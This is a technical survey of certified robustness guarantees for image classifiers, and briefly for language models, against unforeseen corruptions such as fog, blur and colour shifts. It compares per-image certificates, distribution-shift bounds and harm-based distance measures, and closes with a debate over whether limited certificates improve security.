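A half-turn changes a handwritten 6 into a 9. If a classifier labels both digits correctly, its prediction must change at some point during the turn, so no method of proof can validly certify that the prediction stays the same under every rotation of that 6.

Fog limits certificates in a similar way. In thick enough fog, every photograph becomes the same blank picture, and the classifier must give that picture some label, say "panda". If a certificate covers fog of every density, only photographs labelled "panda" can be certified. With 1,000 equally common classes, as in ImageNet's test images, certified accuracy can then be at most 0.1%.

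In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) use a photograph of a rose hip to show that pixel distance does not determine whether a change is harmless. They compare four changes that each alter the most affected pixel value by 240 of the 255 levels. The picture still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or strong saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of another class. A classifier that gave the same label after every change of this size would get that last picture wrong. Requiring the same label only for smaller changes would exclude the fourth change, but also the three harmless ones.

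Any useful guarantee therefore has to leave some changes out. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this without naming every corruption in advance.

### Adding more families

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that an attacker needs only one kind of change that the defender left out. They call for certificates that cover several kinds of change, instead of ever larger radii for one kind.

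An L2 certificate covers little when the attacker may change every pixel value by a small amount. It then covers changes to each value of up to the L2 radius divided by the square root of the number of values. For a radius of 0.5, that is about 2.3 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and only a third of a level on ImageNet.

Adding transformation families is the most direct way to widen coverage. A union of blur and brightness covers pictures with either change, and a composition also covers pictures with both.

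A deterministic verifier can prove a network's robustness to each family in a union separately, so the computing times add up. If the verifier certifies 80% of images for one family and 70% for another, it certifies between 50% and 70% for the union. For a composition, the computing times multiply.

With randomized smoothing, a composition of corruptions needs a higher vote share than a single corruption does. Suppose the families are additive and don't interfere with each other, and each is smoothed with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the largest change allowed. By the usual formula, k changes of this size made at once have a combined size of √k standard deviations.

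| Changes at once | Vote share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% |
| 9 | 99.9% |

With 100,000 randomly changed copies per image, even a unanimous vote can't certify robustness to more than 14 changes at once. Certifying a union of corruption families takes only 84.1% of the vote, however many families it contains, because the attacker can use only one at a time. But the network still has to recognise copies with all the random changes combined, which gets harder with each added family.

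Certifying against several corruptions at once lowers certified accuracy by varying amounts. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet results, adding brightness to rotation lowered it by less than four points, while combining blur, translation, contrast and brightness lowered it far more, even over narrower ranges.

A composition can also cover a corruption that nobody had in mind. Uniform white haze replaces a share t of every pixel value with white, so x becomes (1 − t)x + t. This is the same as lowering the contrast and raising the brightness. The ImageNet certificate for contrast and brightness, with ranges of 40% each, therefore covers uniform haze up to t = 0.28, apart from rounding in the image file. Haze never pushes a pixel value past white, so the problem with clipping doesn't arise.

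Real fog gets thicker with distance and can be patchy, so no single pair of contrast and brightness values reproduces it. Checking whether a certificate covers a new corruption requires a clean and a corrupted version of the same picture. The certificate applies, whatever the corruption is called, if a single pair of values within the certified range turns every clean pixel into its corrupted counterpart.

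### Guarantees for average accuracy

Each certificate discussed so far covers a single picture. Weber's (2023) thesis, *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, which includes the work on TSS, contrasts these certificates with guarantees for a whole population of pictures. Population guarantees put a lower limit on average accuracy when the mix of pictures changes. A system could satisfy such a guarantee and still fail on every foggy picture if fog is rare.

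Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, prove a guarantee of this kind without specifying what the change looks like. They assume only that the old and new mixes overlap enough. Their measure of overlap is the Hellinger distance

H = √(1 − ∫√(p(z)q(z)) dz),

where p(z) and q(z) are the probability densities of a labelled picture z before and after the change. H is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no pictures in common.

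Let e be the classifier's error rate on the old mix. For every new mix within a Hellinger distance ρ, the error rate is at most

e + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e),

as long as ρ² is no larger than 1 − √e.

For example, suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10%, and foggy pictures that could not have occurred before then replace a tenth of its pictures. The Hellinger distance is √(1 − √0.9), or about 0.23. The three terms of the bound are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.08, so the error rate on the new mix is at most 36%.

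A simpler argument gives a better result here. Nine tenths of the pictures are unchanged, and the classifier labels 90% of those correctly, so its accuracy must be at least 81% even if it mislabels every foggy picture. The bound is lower because it covers every change of this size, including one that adds no new pictures but makes the pictures the classifier already mislabels 3.6 times as common.

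| Hellinger distance | Share of entirely new pictures at this distance | Accuracy guaranteed by the bound | Accuracy guaranteed if one knows that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 80.0% | 88.2% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | 53.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 25.2% | 50.6% |

*For a classifier that is 90% accurate on the old mix.*

The bound depends on the classifier only through its error rate, so it applies to any network without added noise or special training. Weber and colleagues estimate the error rate from a finite sample and correct for the sampling error so that their results hold with 99% confidence. They computed certificates for EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, and for language models.

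Weber and colleagues also tested the bound on coloured digits. In the training set, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by colour, so it was almost always right on the training set and failed when the colours were swapped. When they mixed the training set with the colour-swapped set in different proportions, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the measured one. The formula predicts this, because the bound equals the share of entirely new pictures when e is zero, and the classifier got nearly all of those pictures wrong.

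One can check the assumption if only the class frequencies change, because the Hellinger distance then follows directly from them. Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random class mixes for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of Yelp reviews, and the measured errors stayed within the bounds. If the pictures change, as they do from day to night, one has to estimate the distance from samples, which Weber and colleagues call largely an open problem.

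### Distances that don't require overlap

If a camera moves from a clear climate to a permanently foggy one, the old and new pictures may not overlap at all. The Hellinger distance is then 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. For this reason, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the Wasserstein distance instead of a measure of overlap. The Wasserstein distance measures how much the pictures have to change, on average, to turn the old mix into the new one.

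Their classifier makes one random change to each picture, such as a colour shift, and labels the result without a vote. Suppose somebody has already shifted a picture by ε, and the random shift is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The possible results for the original and the shifted picture overlap, so the chance of a correct label can differ by at most

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1.

This limit rises more slowly as ε grows. Its average over many pictures is therefore no higher than its value at the average ε, so the same formula limits the drop in average accuracy. With σ = 0.4 and an original accuracy of 90%, accuracy stays at or above 80% for an average shift of 0.1, and at or above 52% for an average of 0.4. The shift may be large for some pictures and zero for others, which a certificate with one fixed range doesn't allow.

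Certifying a classifier on CIFAR-10 took about 25 seconds, because 100,000 random samples are enough for the whole dataset. TSS needs about that many for a single ImageNet image.

A suitable random step completely removes the effect of some changes. Kumar and colleagues define a colour shift as multiplying red, green and blue by separate factors and then rescaling the picture so that its highest value is 1. If the classifier keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it in the same way, the factor cancels out. This method gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

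But the definition of distance still depends on the choice of transformation. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two pictures as the size of the smallest colour shift that turns one into the other, or as infinite if no colour shift does. If even one picture in a thousand becomes foggy, the average distance is infinite too, and the certificate for colour shifts guarantees nothing.

Another option is to measure distance in pixel values and smooth with random pixel noise. Every corruption is then a finite distance away, but usually too far for a useful guarantee. The slight haze described earlier moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 5.5, and at that distance the formula with σ = 0.5 allows accuracy to fall by almost 100 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues conclude that fixed distance functions may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave weather to future work.

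In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) measure distance in the network's representation space instead. A picture's representation is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. They calculate the worst average loss for any mix of pictures within a given Wasserstein distance in this space, without examples of the new pictures.

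Different networks represent pictures on different scales, so Mehra and colleagues define a common unit of distance. They move every original picture's representation to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong, and define the distance between the original and moved representations as 1. The guaranteed accuracy at a distance of 1 is therefore zero. At a distance of 0.5, it can be at most 75%. The distance is a root mean square, so if all the pictures were equally far from an error, a distance of 0.5 would be enough to move a quarter of them to one. If some were closer, it would be enough to move more.

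Real pictures beyond this range can still cause few errors. For one training method, several new mixes lay at a distance of 1.2, where the certificate guarantees no accuracy, yet measured accuracy was between 75% and 90%. Mehra and colleagues use this spread to argue that a few benchmarks can't represent all the conditions in which a system will be used. But it also shows that the worst case is a poor predictor of accuracy under a typical corruption.

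Measuring the distance to a new corruption requires pictures that contain it. If those pictures are labelled, one can simply measure the classifier's accuracy on them. The certificate is more useful for comparing networks before deployment. Mehra and colleagues also present a training method that improves the guaranteed loss, but they accept that no method can generalise to arbitrary new domains.

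### Carrying a guarantee over to unknown noise

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) restricts how concentrated the changes may be. It studies random alterations to a prompt, such as typing errors or different formatting, that people can read easily but that lower a language model's accuracy.

Their proof starts from a reference distribution, which is uniform over a box. Each number that represents the input can change within a fixed interval, and all combinations of changes are equally likely. The real distribution D is unknown, but it has to meet two conditions:

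- D places at most a small probability ε outside the box.
- Inside the box, the density of D is nowhere more than K times the uniform density. (Zhou and colleagues write K as a density limit multiplied by the volume of the box.)

If a set of changes has probability P under the uniform distribution, its probability under D is then at most KP + ε. This applies to the set of changes that cause an error. For example, suppose K is 5 and ε is 1%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% under D, one has to show that the error rate under uniform changes is at most (10% − 1%) / 5, or 1.8%.

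The guarantee can apply to unlisted image corruptions because it doesn't require a name or formula for D, but K grows very quickly with the number of values in the image. Suppose the changes to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture are independent, and the density of each is at most 1% above uniform. K can then be as large as 1.01 to the power 3,072, or about 19 trillion. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% under D would then require an error rate of at most about 5 in a quadrillion under uniform changes, which no one could establish by testing samples.

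For many corruptions, no finite K exists. Brightening adds the same amount to every pixel value, so all brightness changes lie on a single line through the 3,072-dimensional box, and a uniformly random change has zero probability of landing on that line. The same problem affects any corruption with fewer random parameters than pixel values, including the fog and snow that most programs draw. Adding slight camera noise would make K finite but still enormous.

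Zhou and colleagues avoid the high-dimensional calculation by considering only how much the change affects the model's lead for the correct answer over each rival. For the final layer, this is a single number, so the box becomes an interval and K can be small. However, they use half of the altered prompts to find the interval and the other half to test it, so they need samples from the supposedly unknown distribution.

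The certificates allow a 10% error rate under random alterations, so they don't cover every alteration. Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the model's scores by subtracting the predicted average shift that the alterations cause.

| Model | Formatting changes, before correction | After | Text changes, before correction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 17.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
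| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4% | 55.7% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

*Average share of prompts certified, using Chebyshev's inequality.*

When the researchers altered the certified prompts, the models answered nearly all of them correctly, so the certificates were conservative. A similar approach might work for images, with enough foggy pictures to estimate the interval. It would give a guarantee for fog without a formula for fog, but not for a corruption nobody has seen.

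### Measuring harm instead of size

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a distance, Projected Displacement, that depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. A direction is unsafe if moving a picture far enough along it changes the picture's true label. For each unsafe direction, one divides how far the change moves the picture along it by the distance at which the true label changes. The threat is the highest of these ratios.

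For example, suppose there is only one unsafe direction, and the true label changes after 10 units along it. A change of 5 units in that direction has a threat of 0.5. A change of 20 units at right angles to it has a threat of zero. A change of 20 units at 60 degrees to it moves the picture 10 units in the unsafe direction, so it has a threat of 1.

With perfect knowledge of the true labels, this measure would avoid the problem of the 6 and the 9. Any change that alters the picture's true label goes at least as far as the class boundary in its own direction, so its threat is at least 1. Changes with a threat below 1 therefore leave the true label the same, and a perfect classifier would be robust to all of them.

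Nobody knows the true label of every possible picture, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training pictures with other labels. A harmful direction that these pictures don't represent could therefore get too low a threat score. In their ImageNet experiments, noise, blur and compression of large L2 size had low threat scores, but changes that altered the true label did not.

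A new corruption is easy to check with this measure because this requires only the clean picture, the corrupted one and the training data. Turning the measure into a certificate would be much harder. Muthukumar and colleagues measure empirical accuracy by testing classifiers with a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. A certificate would have to cover all changes with a low threat, some of which are far larger than any radius that smoothing with pixel noise can certify. The set is also convex, meaning that it contains every blend of two allowed pictures. A deterministic verifier would have to handle large changes to thousands of pixels at once, and its bounds are very loose for such changes.

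Perceptual distances try to measure how different two pictures look to people. DreamSim, for example, is a neural network fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that attackers can fool all such networks. If an attacker can make the network output a small distance for two clearly different pictures, a certificate for every picture within a small perceptual distance has to cover some pictures of other classes, and the limit from the start of this section applies again. A useful certificate would need a proof about the distance network as well as the classifier.

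### Two certificates from 2026

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tests a certificate on corrupted pictures after calibrating it only on clean ones. The certificate concerns flips, which are changes in the predicted label when a picture is perturbed in a chosen way. A flip is impossible if the winning class leads by more than √2 times the L2 length of the change in the class scores. The calibration estimates how large that change usually is.

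The method certified only 0.02% to 0.8% of predictions on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% on clean pictures in the same runs. None of the certified predictions on corrupted pictures flipped, which is encouraging but weak evidence because so few were certified. Calibration of this kind normally assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the ones used for calibration, so the statistical guarantee doesn't automatically extend to corrupted pictures.

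*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) uses "unseen" differently, to mean new combinations of known concepts. One experiment tests models that recognise birds from their parts under three strengths each of noise, blur and reduced contrast. In one version, the models also train on these three types of corruption. The experiment measures average risk under the nine conditions, so it doesn't provide a guarantee for other types of corruption.

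### Does a limited certificate improve security?

Cullen and colleagues think certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A user who hears that a model is certified may not know which changes the certificate covers and may drop other precautions. The certificate also doesn't show whether somebody has tampered with the picture, since a smoothed classifier can certify a wrong label. Publishing the certificates could help attackers, who would know which changes aren't worth trying.

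Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They accept this, but reply that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. Another objection is that certificates are still a research topic, meant for specialists who understand their limits. They answer that specialists also need clear statements of scope, and that other people will rely on the specialists' descriptions.

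Neither argument shows that the proofs are wrong. The risk that Cullen and colleagues describe depends on what users believe, and they cite no study that measures how users interpret certificates for image classifiers. They suggest practical improvements, such as comparing how much computation different methods need on equal terms and testing on data closer to real use. They also want developers to explain what a certified radius means for each dataset, because an L2 radius of 2 around an image might take in many other clean images in one dataset and none in another.
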